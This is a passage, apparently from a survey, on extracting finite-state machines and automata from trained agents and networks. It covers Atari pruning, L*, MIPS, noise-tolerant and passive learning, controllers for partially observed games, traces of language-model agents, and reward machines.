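To find out what determines the choice, the researchers developed "differential attention". They take two screens, o₁ and o₂, that lead to different branches, and look for units in the observation code that differ between them. For each such unit, they change o₂ gradually into o₁ and add up how much each pixel contributes to the change in the unit's value before rounding, f. The contributions Sᵢ of the pixels satisfy

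Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

so they account for the whole difference. In Pong, the most important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the agent was watching the ball in order to hit it. In fact, the ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent chose its loop by this difference.

Functional pruning tests whether a choice matters for the score. At each decision point, the program removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and makes the machine take the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set amount, the branch stays out. The table gives the results for two pairs of autoencoders, the smaller pair first:

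| Game | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Decision points in minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 / 384 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| Bowling | 608 / 630 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 |
| Boxing | 1,274 / 1,097 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 14 |
| Breakout | 2,479 / 1,659 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 / 895 | 43 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 9 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 / 2,244 | 46 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 17 |
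| Space Invaders | 1,700 / 1,914 | 102 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 11 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 / 1,389 | 195 / 249 | 184 / 230 | 41 / 19 |

Pruning reduced every Atari machine to a fixed sequence of actions without lowering its score, and one Ms. Pac-Man machine gained 20 points. Agents trained with R2D2, a stronger learning method, showed the same pattern. They scored about 10,000 in Ms. Pac-Man instead of 3,060, but their machines still needed no decision points after pruning.

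A fixed sequence is enough because these versions of the games are deterministic. Danesh and colleagues point out that a network still doesn't have to learn one, and they had expected the agents to use the screen in more general ways. Their Bowling agent did react to the screen before pruning, unlike Koul and colleagues' agent, although both scored 60. Pruning shows only that these reactions earned no points in a game that always unfolds the same way. One would have to query the network to find out what the agent would do if the ball started somewhere else.

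Observations mattered more in three control tasks with random variation. In Lunar Lander, most decision points remained after pruning, and the distance to the ground was usually the most important feature. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, only two decision points remained. The agent pushes the cart left in one state and right in the other. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and the switch back depends on both velocity and angle.

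The method had trouble with randomised versions of the Atari games. The state sequences from different games overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only one game. Danesh and colleagues suggest two explanations. The autoencoders or the simplification steps may be inadequate, or the agent may have stored many separate action sequences and may follow the one that best fits what it sees. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the second is, better extraction wouldn't produce a simpler machine.

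### Minimal machines and readable machines

L* always returns a minimal machine, so it too merges situations that a person would describe differently. In the two-key machine, for example, an agent that has just opened its first door is in the same state as one that has seen nothing yet.

The problem with gaps largely disappears if L* queries the bare network. L* must determine the result of every symbol in every state, so it can't use a missing entry to merge two states. If its queries and counterexamples cover the whole action sequence, it also avoids the error seen in Boxing, where a fixed sequence of actions became a machine that branches on the screen. But the gaps return if the experimenter marks impossible histories as "don't care".

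The main advantage of a minimal machine is that it doesn't depend on how the network stores information. With the same input symbols and correct answers, two networks that behave identically give the same machine, apart from the names of the states. Machines read from memory lack this property. Danesh and colleagues got 728 or 895 states from one Ms. Pac-Man agent, depending on the autoencoders. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* points out that a badly chosen division of the memory can leave unnecessary states even after minimising. The minimal machine is therefore the better choice for checking whether retraining has changed an agent, or for showing how many situations the agent must tell apart.

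None of this makes the states easy to understand. Recording more in each table entry can help, because a minimal machine must separate states whose outputs differ. If the entries for the two-key agent also record whether it has opened a door yet, the machine has six states instead of three, and "nothing seen yet" is separate from "door just opened". The experimenter has to choose these extra outputs beforehand, and each one can double the number of states. Reading the network's memory may reveal distinctions the experimenter didn't think to record, though some may be accidents of training.

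### MIPS: from states to Python code

A list of states can also be the wrong form for an explanation. A short program with one integer variable can describe an agent that stores every key it finds and uses two per door, but no finite-state machine can. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns recurrent networks into Python programs.

MIPS begins by searching for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy. It then rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers. Next, it clusters the memory vectors and looks for one of two patterns:

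- If there are 2ᵇ clusters, they may represent b bits. MIPS tries the possible ways of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.
- If the clusters form a regular lattice, they may represent whole numbers. For example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so MIPS can read them as 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, which gives the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

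Last, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the transitions and outputs. In a network that adds binary numbers, it found four clusters, which represented the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program used the standard method of adding column by column and carrying the 1. Michaud and colleagues then used the proof tool Dafny to verify that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far longer than those tested.

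MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 from examples, but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so it didn't test MIPS on networks that make mistakes. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise in the memory put a few wrong numbers into the transition table, and it then found no formula that fitted. On others, such as reporting which number had appeared most often, the network used continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters. MIPS also solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, although each of these tasks needs at most eight states.

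Two of its programs behave the same way, but only one is easy to understand. Both use five variables to add up the last five numbers in a list. The readable one stores the five numbers and adds them. The other, from a network whose weights MIPS had not simplified, starts with values such as 198 and 483 and updates them with formulas like b − c − d − e + x + 480.

### Networks designed for extraction

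A recent successor, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), changes the network itself so that its memory is easier to read. At each step, an agent on a grid of symbols reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The agent learns from recordings that show what an expert program read, wrote and did, but not the program's internal state.

The agent's network has a separate matrix A[x] for each input symbol x, and it updates its memory by multiplication:

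hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

Other matrices give scores for the possible symbols to write and directions to move, and the agent chooses the highest. A finite-state machine is a special case of this. For the two-key agent, the matrix for k would be:

| Next state | from 0 | from 1 | from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In one version of the network, the entries in each column are probabilities that add up to 1. After training, a column might contain 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 instead of 0, 1 and 0. To extract a machine, one keeps only the largest entry in each column. For the version without this restriction, Papazov and colleagues group memory vectors by distance, much as the older clustering methods do.

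The hardest task Papazov and colleagues tried was imitating a 15-state program that can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer. A network with 4,335 parameters learned from 75 recordings of five simulated programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then worked on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, including for five programs not seen in training. For this task, and for binary and decimal addition and multiplication, they proved that the machines extracted from their trained networks are exactly equivalent to the expert. They could prove this because the extracted machines and the expert are all finite-state machines. Proofs about the networks themselves also depend on assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers support with tests.

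These guarantees are stronger than those for any of the Atari machines, but the conditions were much easier. The agents saw one symbol at a time from a small alphabet, the expert was a known finite-state machine, and the researchers designed the network for extraction. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks, which handled binary arithmetic on very long inputs too, but the extraction results are for the specially designed networks.

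## Random policies and learning from recorded play

L* assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, but many trained agents choose their actions at random, using probabilities computed by a policy network. An agent that has learned the two-key rule might open a door nine times out of ten when it holds two keys, and walk past it the tenth time. An experimenter can record the most probable action instead, but only if they can read the probabilities and not just see the agent's actions.

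### How one wrong answer creates false states

L* assumes every table entry is correct. Suppose the two-key agent opens the door by accident on the query nd (nothing, then a door), and all its other answers follow the rule. The row of n then matches no other row, so L* makes it a new state. The resulting machine opens a door without any keys after one, three or five empty observations. If the teacher returns the counterexample nnnd, L* finds a suffix that seems to separate nn from the empty history and adds another state, ending with five states instead of three. A correct teacher would reject this machine too, with nd as the counterexample, but L* can't learn from it because its table already has "open" for nd.

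Even rare accidents of this kind matter. The finished table for the two-key agent covers 37 sequences. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 37 are right only about 15% of the time. Making each query five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 96%.

Repeating a query and taking the majority answer works only if the errors are independent and there is a clear majority. An agent that opens the door half the time has no usual action, so the observation table has to hold probabilities.

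### Probabilities with a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to language models, networks that output a probability for each possible next symbol. Their method extracts a probabilistic automaton in which each state has its own next-symbol probabilities and each symbol leads from there to exactly one next state.

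Plain L* would need a separate state for every distinct set of probabilities, so the adapted version treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. Each entry is the probability of a sequence's last symbol given the symbols before it. Whole-sequence probabilities would not work because they shrink towards zero as sequences get longer, so all long sequences would look alike.

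Since rows that match within a tolerance don't fall into distinct groups by themselves, Weiss and colleagues sort the histories into groups and then only ever split them:

1. Put histories with similar rows into the same group.
2. Split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol.
3. Split groups further until every two members are within t of each other.
4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have created new conflicts.

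Each remaining group becomes a state. The algorithm can stop at any time, and the machine's probabilities will be within t of the network's for every history in the table. For histories outside the table, the only check is by sampling, which used up to 500 sequences per equivalence query.

The tolerance t can determine which machine the algorithm accepts. On one language with 20 symbols and t = 0.1, it accepted a one-state machine whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. With t = 0.05 and no cut-offs for unlikely symbols, the machine had 152 states and differed 9.3% of the time.

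The method did best on small artificial languages. It recovered the correct machines, with 9, 5 and 4 states, for three languages that require unlimited memory of the past. On six harder languages, including some from natural language and biology, a table of which symbol tends to follow the last few was clearly better. In one case, the table disagreed with the network on 9.9% of predictions, while the extracted machine disagreed on 30.1% despite its 4,999 states.

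For a policy, the entries would be action probabilities. An experimenter who can't read them from the network has to estimate them by repeating each query. Getting within 0.05 of the true value takes about 400 runs.

### Errors that repetition cannot fix

Repeating a query and taking the majority answer does not correct every error. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) studies the use of a language model as the teacher. The model is given an English description of a regular language and classifies each sequence as belonging to it or not. If the model is right less than half the time on some sequence, repeating the query makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini had several such sequences when asked which binary numbers are divisible by three.

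Their algorithm, CAPAL, doesn't require two rows to be identical. It compares two histories on many suffixes and counts how often the answers differ. Let η be the share of wrong answers. If both histories lead to the same state, their answers differ only when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability

p₀ = 2η(1 − η)

For η = 0.1 this is 18%. CAPAL puts the histories in the same state if the observed share of differences is at most p₀ plus a margin for chance. The margin shrinks as the number of suffixes grows. When the teacher returns a counterexample, CAPAL uses its label instead of the stored answer, which would correct the false entry for nd above.

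In one run, the target accepted sequences with an even number of a's, and 10% of the answers were wrong. CAPAL found the right two states but marked both as accepting, because the answer for the sequence "a" was wrong. The teacher returned "a" as a counterexample, and CAPAL's second hypothesis was correct.

The proof that CAPAL finds the exact machine with high probability requires η below one half and a perfect equivalence check. The formula for p₀ also assumes that errors on different sequences are independent, which may not be true of a language model's errors. The test is unreliable when two states rarely behave differently. For the two-key agent, holding no keys and holding one key lead to a different last action on only one of the twelve suffixes of length one or two. With η = 0.1, the expected share of differences is 23% for these two states and 18% for identical ones, and twelve suffixes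 are too few to distinguish these rates.

The next table shows how often each algorithm found the exact DFA with GPT-4o as the teacher. Angluin and others published LearnAnyway, an algorithm for handling wrong answers, in 1997.

| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong answers | L* | TTT | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| after step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
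| reasoning, then a second check | 4.4% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| by writing a program once | 1.3% | 67.8% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 92.8% |

CAPAL was best in four of the five settings. All the percentages are multiples of 1/28, so there were probably 28 targets, and LearnAnyway's lead in the third row would be one target. Better answers helped more than a better algorithm did, since plain L* with the program as its teacher beat CAPAL with a model that reasoned step by step.

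Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with a faulty equivalence check that missed up to 10% of wrong hypotheses, and CAPAL typically still succeeded in 80–95% of runs. This is encouraging for neural networks, where no perfect check exists, but a check that always misses the same rare trigger is a harder case than one that fails at random.

CAPAL is useful only for some questions about a trained agent. If the aim is to describe the network itself, its mistakes are part of what is being learned, so none of its answers are wrong. Persistent errors matter when the experimenter wants the rule the network was supposed to learn, or when the software that translates images and actions into symbols misreads some of them.

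### Merging histories from recorded play

Passive learning uses no queries at all. It starts from recordings of the agent's play and looks for a small machine that could have produced them. The best-known algorithm for random behaviour is Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994. A later version, IOAlergia, handles systems with inputs and outputs, such as agents. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe the general procedure:

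1. Arrange the recordings in a tree. The root is the empty history, each branch is an observation with the agent's response, and each branch has a count of how often it occurred.
2. Make the root the first state.
3. Take a node directly below an existing state and compare it with the existing states. If its future looks statistically like that of one of them, merge the two. Their successors on the same observation and action then have to merge as well.
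4. If it matches none of them, make it a new state.
5. When no nodes are left, turn the counts into probabilities.

The comparison in step 3 is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the two-key agent sometimes fails to open a door, and the recordings contain these made-up counts:

| History | Times a door came next | Times the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|
| kk | 50 | 45 |
| kkn | 20 | 17 |
| k | 40 | 0 |

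Let f₁ out of n₁ and f₂ out of n₂ be the counts for two histories. Alergia considers them compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where ε sets how strict the test is. With the usual ε = 0.05, the square root on the left is about 1.36. For kk and kkn, the shares are 0.90 and 0.85. The difference of 0.05 is well below the limit of 0.50, so these histories can merge. For kk and k, the difference is 0.90 and the limit is 0.41, so they stay apart. The algorithm repeats this for every observation and every continuation that the two histories share.

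The test merges too many histories when data are scarce. If the agent had met three doors after kk and opened all of them, and three after k and opened none, the difference would be 1 and the limit 1.57, so the test would merge the two histories. Each history needs at least eight observations before the test can separate them, even if they disagree completely.

von Berg and Aichernig saw this kind of error with a simulated car alarm that fails to register a closing door 10% of the time. From 200 recordings of 10 to 20 steps, IOAlergia produced a machine with one state too few. They also tried a rule for recordings that contain mistakes, which allows a merge if the number of contradictions is plausible for an assumed error rate. From the same recordings, this rule recovered the machine for an alarm without the fault. That is the right answer for someone who wants the intended design, but someone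 studying the device itself would have lost the very thing they were looking for.

### What recordings leave out

Recordings contain no examples of what the agent would not do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) cites a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can identify every finite-state machine from accepted sequences alone. Alergia partly avoids this limit because it also uses how often sequences occur. If a finite-state policy produced the recordings, the algorithm's result converges to that policy as the data grow.

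Even so, convergence applies only to situations that occur in the recordings. Recordings from the circular track, for example, would never show how the agent responds to kk, but a single query would.

Queries also need less data to find the right structure. Weiss and colleagues gave Alergia 500,000 sequences from each of their three networks with unlimited memory:

| Language | Correct number of states | L* with a tolerance | Alergia |
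|---|---|---|---|
| first | 9 | 9 | 56 |
| second | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| third | 4 | 4 | 47 |

Alergia's machines still predicted the most likely next symbol well, with error rates between 0.4% and 2.3%. A machine that predicts well can therefore still misrepresent how many situations the network distinguishes.

### LEXPOP: from a recurrent policy to a checked controller

Recordings are enough if the goal is a controller that plays well in one particular game. LEXPOP, a system by Hudák and colleagues, learns from recorded play, although the researchers had the trained networks and could have queried them. The games have hidden information, and the researchers have a complete model of each.

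LEXPOP first trains a recurrent policy on simulated games with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's memory is an LSTM layer with 32 units. The system then records the policy's observations and actions and extracts a finite-state controller from them in one of two ways.

One way to learn a controller from recorded play is to run Alergia with a χ² test in place of its usual statistical test, which separates states more readily. The number of memory nodes (the controller's states) depends on the data, and the user can't easily control it.

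The other is a second neural network that learns to imitate the recorded actions. Its memory passes through a layer with one unit for each memory node, and the user chooses the number of nodes. The layer gives each node a probability, and the finished controller draws its next node from these probabilities. Gradients can't pass through a random draw, so during training the researchers use a Gumbel-softmax layer, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. They gradually sharpen the approximation until it is close to a real draw.

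To get the controller, the program feeds every combination of current memory node n and observation z through the trained network once. It records the action probabilities π(a | n, z) and the memory probabilities μ(n′ | n, z), then removes nodes that the controller can never reach.

The last step is the exact evaluation. If the game is in state s and the controller in node n, the probability that they move to s′ and n′ is

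P(s′, n′ | s, n) = μ(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ π(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

where T is the game's own transition probability. From the resulting Markov chain, the model checker Storm computes the controller's exact expected score or chance of success.

The table compares the results with SAYNT, a leading planning program that works directly from the game's model. Higher values are better in every row. The networks' values come from simulation, and all values except SAYNT's are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

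| Game | Game states | Network | Alergia controller (nodes) | Gumbel-softmax controller, 3 nodes | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
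| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Three memory nodes were enough to keep most of the network's performance in all seven games. In maze-10, Alergia needed 20 nodes to reach the same score, though its results varied less from run to run. SAYNT was better on the two smallest games and clearly worse on the rest. The whole process took about half an hour per game, most of it spent on training.

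As with the Atari machines, similar scores don't prove similar behaviour, and the network may keep track of much more than a three-node controller can.

### The gap on harder tasks

Hudák and colleagues also tried families of up to 12,000 related games, where one controller must do as well as possible in its worst game. LEXPOP trains a policy on a few games, extracts a controller, and uses another program to find the game in which that controller does worst. It then adds that game to the training set and repeats the process. In a drone task, choosing the new games at random instead made training unstable, and the controllers performed far worse than the network.

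LEXPOP beat RFPG, the best earlier method, when the individual games had many states. In a family of drone games with up to 44,000 states each, both kinds of LEXPOP controller had a worst-case chance of success of 0.59. RFPG, which could handle only controllers without memory in that family, had a worst-case chance of 0.01. RFPG did better on the two families whose games had fewer than 400 states, although one of these families contained 12,000 games.

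Extraction lost more performance in these tasks than in single games. In one task, avoid-large, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. To test whether the cause was poor imitation or too little memory, the researchers trained a version of the imitating network without the layer that forces its continuous memory into a few nodes. This version performed as well as the original policy on the same games, so the recordings and the training method were good enough, and the limit on memory accounts for the gap.

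The test doesn't reveal how many nodes would close the gap, or whether any finite number would.

### Opponents in repeated games

An agent can also build an automaton of another player while playing against it. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) treats the opponent as a finite-state machine whose inputs are the learner's moves and whose outputs are the opponent's replies. Its variant of L*, called US-L* (for "unsupervised"), has no teacher, so it builds its table from the moves the opponent has actually made. Once the learner has a machine, it computes the best strategy against it.

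The choice of strategy can depend on states that ordinary play never reveals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the learner earns 50 points in ten rounds by always defecting. Against the "grim" machine, which defects in every round after the learner's first defection, the same strategy earns 14. Cooperating throughout earns 30 against either. The learner has to defect to find out which opponent it faces, and if the opponent is grim, it can't restore cooperation afterward.

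This makes exploration risky, unlike a membership query to a network that can be reset. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, added a strategy that tries moves to see how the opponent reacts. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their learner did better than both non-adaptive players and reinforcement learning agents, and exploration improved its results significantly. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, analysed how hard it is to learn an opponent's automaton in a restricted two-player setting.

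A later paper, *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011), says the method needs much less data than Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that builds no model of the opponent. It adds that no one had compared the method with reinforcement learning that does build such a model, which would have been a fairer test.

Its main objection is about opponents that also learn. A learning rule can in principle be a finite-state machine, but the machine for Q-learning with a gradually shrinking learning rate would be far too large to infer. The modelling player also has to be more powerful than its opponent, since it has to represent the opponent's machine as well as its own. It's unclear what would happen if two modelling players played each other.

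### Language-model agents

Researchers have started to apply passive learning to the long records of tool calls and replies left by agents built on language models. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tests computer security. They recorded 20 runs of at most 20 steps each on each of 12 practice machines.

The raw records are too varied for automata learning, because the agent rarely types the same command twice or gets the same text back. ATLAS has a language model create categories for actions and responses, merge those with similar meanings, and label every step. Alergia then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain for each practice machine. Each state has a label for an action and its result, so the chain describes the agent and its environment together.

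In one chain, after finding the information it needed, the agent acted on it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. This would be hard to see in a single run. Some of the chains were too large to read, so the researchers simplified them. They cut one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success, and another from 41 to 7 by dropping unlikely transitions and merging states that lead back to one another. In the second case, one of the merged groups also included a step that mattered for success.

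The researchers also used the chains to guide two smaller language models on the same practice machines. The guide tracked the current state and suggested one step at a time.

| Model | Successes without help | Successes with step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| 14 billion parameters | 1 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

Giving the models the most common successful route in advance worked less well, and the smaller model then succeeded only once. So the chains contain useful information. But the researchers tested each chain on the same practice machine it came from, and the guide also listed commands that the original agent had used, so these results don't show that ATLAS captured a general strategy.

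The results also call for caution because the same language model played and invented the categories. Twenty runs of 20 steps give at most 400 steps, or about seven for each of the chain's 57 states, which is very little data for estimating probabilities. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have tested only one kind of task, and they plan to study whether people understand the chains.

Cho and colleagues use a much simpler merge rule, which merges all histories that end with the same kind of step. The machine therefore has one state for each kind of step, plus a start state. On twelve public collections of agent records, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, never more than Alergia's. Nearly every step in new records followed a transition in the machine. Statistics based on the machine's states also helped predict which runs would fail. On the collection where this worked best, a failed run got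 a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time.

The state of such a machine depends only on the last step. For the two-key agent, the machine would merge the histories k and kk because both end with a key. It would still fit every real record, but it would also allow the agent to open a door after a single key, which the agent never does.

The same limit affects their most striking result. On a set of customer-service tasks, one machine built from the records of four language models fitted all four perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the choice of model does. That seems plausible if order means only which steps can follow which. But the four models may take the same transitions with very different frequencies, or for reasons that depend on earlier steps, and the machine would still fit them all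 perfectly.

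## Recovering the rules of the game

L* can also learn a machine for the game's rules, rather than for the agent that plays it. This machine reads moves, and its states differ in which continuations are legal. Any program that implements the game can answer membership queries. A game that must end within a fixed number of moves has finitely many legal sequences, and a DFA can recognize any finite set of sequences, a textbook theorem that *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (2026) uses. A machine for the rules of such a game therefore exists, but it may be too large to find or store.

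### From tic-tac-toe to chess

Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 legal move sequences, counting the empty one, but they lead to only 5,478 positions. Each position allows at most nine moves, so a full table has fewer than 50,000 entries. The minimal machine is even smaller, partly because all finished games share one state, as no further move is legal in any of them. The |Σ|n² bound gives roughly 270 million membership queries at most, which is many for such a simple game but feasible for a computer.

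John Tromp estimates in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Tromp and others drew two million random candidate positions and found, for each, either a game that reaches it or a proof that none does. In the thread *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp reports that 56,011 of the first million were legal, which puts the total at (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10⁴⁴ with 95% confidence. Listing every legal position at a billion per second would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ years, and L* makes many queries for each state. A finite-state machine for chess would need even more states than there are legal positions, because the rules on repeated positions require it to remember earlier ones.

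### What abstraction can save

Merging move orders that reach the same board reduces the number of states in tic-tac-toe about a hundredfold. Merging also helps in chess, where positions multiply more slowly than move sequences, as *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) explains. But a typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, and the estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ chess positions already counts each one only once.

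Treating rotations and reflections as the same position cuts tic-tac-toe to 765 positions. L* would not merge these positions by itself, because they can have different legal continuations. For example, the top-right corner is a legal second move after a first move in the top-left corner, but not after a first move in the top-right. To merge them, the learner needs an extra rule for renaming the moves. Even then, the number of positions falls by at most a factor of eight, which makes no practical difference to chess.

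Simplifying the rules reduces the number of positions more, but it changes the game. Gourion proved that chess without pawn promotion has fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal diagrams, less than a millionth of Tromp's total.

An abstraction is exact only if the positions it merges have the same legal continuations. A tic-tac-toe machine that records which squares are occupied, but not by whom, needs only 512 states. It's correct if play always continues until the board is full, but it fails for the normal game because the occupied squares alone don't determine whether a player already has three in a row.

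A different kind of description can be much shorter than a table. *Regular Games* (2025) presents a language in which the rules are a small automaton that reads and changes variables, such as the contents of each square. The number of positions stays the same, but nobody has to list them. L* can't produce such a description because it returns a plain list of states. Other learners can aim for playable models instead of exact ones. In *Learning Finite State Machines with Gameplay Video*, Goel and Guzdial (2025) built a playable Pac-Man model that reproduced the behaviour of the game's entities in most cases.

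### Reward machines

Often the unknown part of a game is what it rewards, which is a much smaller target. A reward machine is a Mealy machine that reads events in the game and outputs rewards. Its states track which parts of a task are done. Suppose a robot earns a point for fetching coffee and taking it to an office, but fails if it steps on a decoration:

| State | on coffee | on office | on decoration |
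|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (start) | 0, go to "has coffee" | 0, stay | 0, go to "finished" |
| has coffee | 0, stay | 1, go to "finished" | 0, go to "finished" |
| finished | 0, stay | 0, stay | 0, stay |

Three states are enough however large the building is.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A robot that observes only its position breaks this assumption, because the office sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't. The assumption holds again if the robot tracks the reward machine's state w along with the game's state x. Q-learning then estimates the long-term value q(x, w, a) of each action a and updates it after every step:

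q(x, w, a) ← (1 − α) · q(x, w, a) + α · (r + γ · maxₐ′ q(x′, w′, a′))

Here r is the reward, x′ and w′ are the next states, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If nobody supplies the reward machine, the agent has to learn it too.

### Answering queries by playing

Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, use L* to learn a DFA that accepts exactly the histories that end in a reward. The agent acts as the teacher:

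- For a membership query, it plays until it manages to produce the queried history, then reports whether it got the reward.
- For an equivalence query, it searches its log for a history where the hypothesis predicts the reward wrongly. If there is none, it keeps playing until a reward, or a missing one, contradicts the hypothesis.

This method provably converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 in the limit, under three conditions. A DFA must be able to track the reward, the underlying learning algorithm must itself converge to an optimal policy, and that algorithm must keep choosing every action in every state with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. The proof also assumes that the reward is not random. It relies on L* making a limited number of queries. If every step of a history has some minimum probability, the agent will eventually produce that history, and the same is true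 of any counterexample.

Producing a queried history can take a very long time. In one test world, a move has its intended effect 60% of the time, so a sequence of twenty intended moves succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. The proof also seems to assume that every queried history is possible. L* may query a history in which a robot jumps between distant squares, and an agent that kept trying to produce it would never finish. In the experiments, the agent gave up after a set number of attempts and answered "no reward". This prevents endless attempts, but it also gives false answers about histories that are possible but hard to produce.

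The results fit this explanation. One test used a gambling machine with several arms, which paid, for example, for pulling arm 1 four times and then arm 3. Every sequence of pulls is possible, and L* did much better than EDSM, a passive method that merges states. The other test used a robot on a 5 × 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to collect. When fruit gave a reward only after the robot had cleaned all the stains, EDSM came close to the best policy. L* did poorly with one of the two learning algorithms and made no significant progress with the other, where it slowly built a large DFA that fitted only the particular map. When fruit gave a reward only after two moves to the right, L* found the best policy after roughly 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one. This reward depends only on the last three actions, so the relevant histories are short.

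In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) train the agent to answer the queries. To answer a membership query, the agent must find out whether a sequence of events would produce a particular sequence of rewards. For each query, they build a temporary reward machine that gives a point whenever the next event in the sequence occurs. One Q-function learns from these points, and another learns from the game's real rewards. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the program enters "no" in the table, but corrects the entry if the sequence turns up later. The temporary machine neither rewards nor penalises other events, so it encourages the agent to produce the events in the right order, but others may occur in between.

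The researchers compared the method with three others on tasks that require events in a set order. The table shows the average number of training steps needed to reach an optimal policy:

| Task | With L* | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Office: visit a, b, a, c | 0.2 million | not within 1 million |
| Office: visit b, c, a, repeatedly | 1.8 million | not within 2 million |
| Office: visit c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
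| Minecraft-style world: make a hammer | 190,000 | not within 400,000 |
| Minecraft-style world: make a spear | 170,000 | not within 250,000 |

The paper reports that the method was at least 88.8% faster than the others, but 4.0 million steps is only about 11% fewer than 4.5 million.

Xu and colleagues also prove convergence, provided that each episode lasts at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of game states and |A| the number of reward machine states. The office has 108 squares, so the theorem requires episodes of more than 10³³ steps. The experiments used 200 to 800. The method therefore worked well under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

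### Random rewards

If rewards are random, the same history can produce different rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), ordinary methods then find no consistent machine, or find a huge one that fits the noise.

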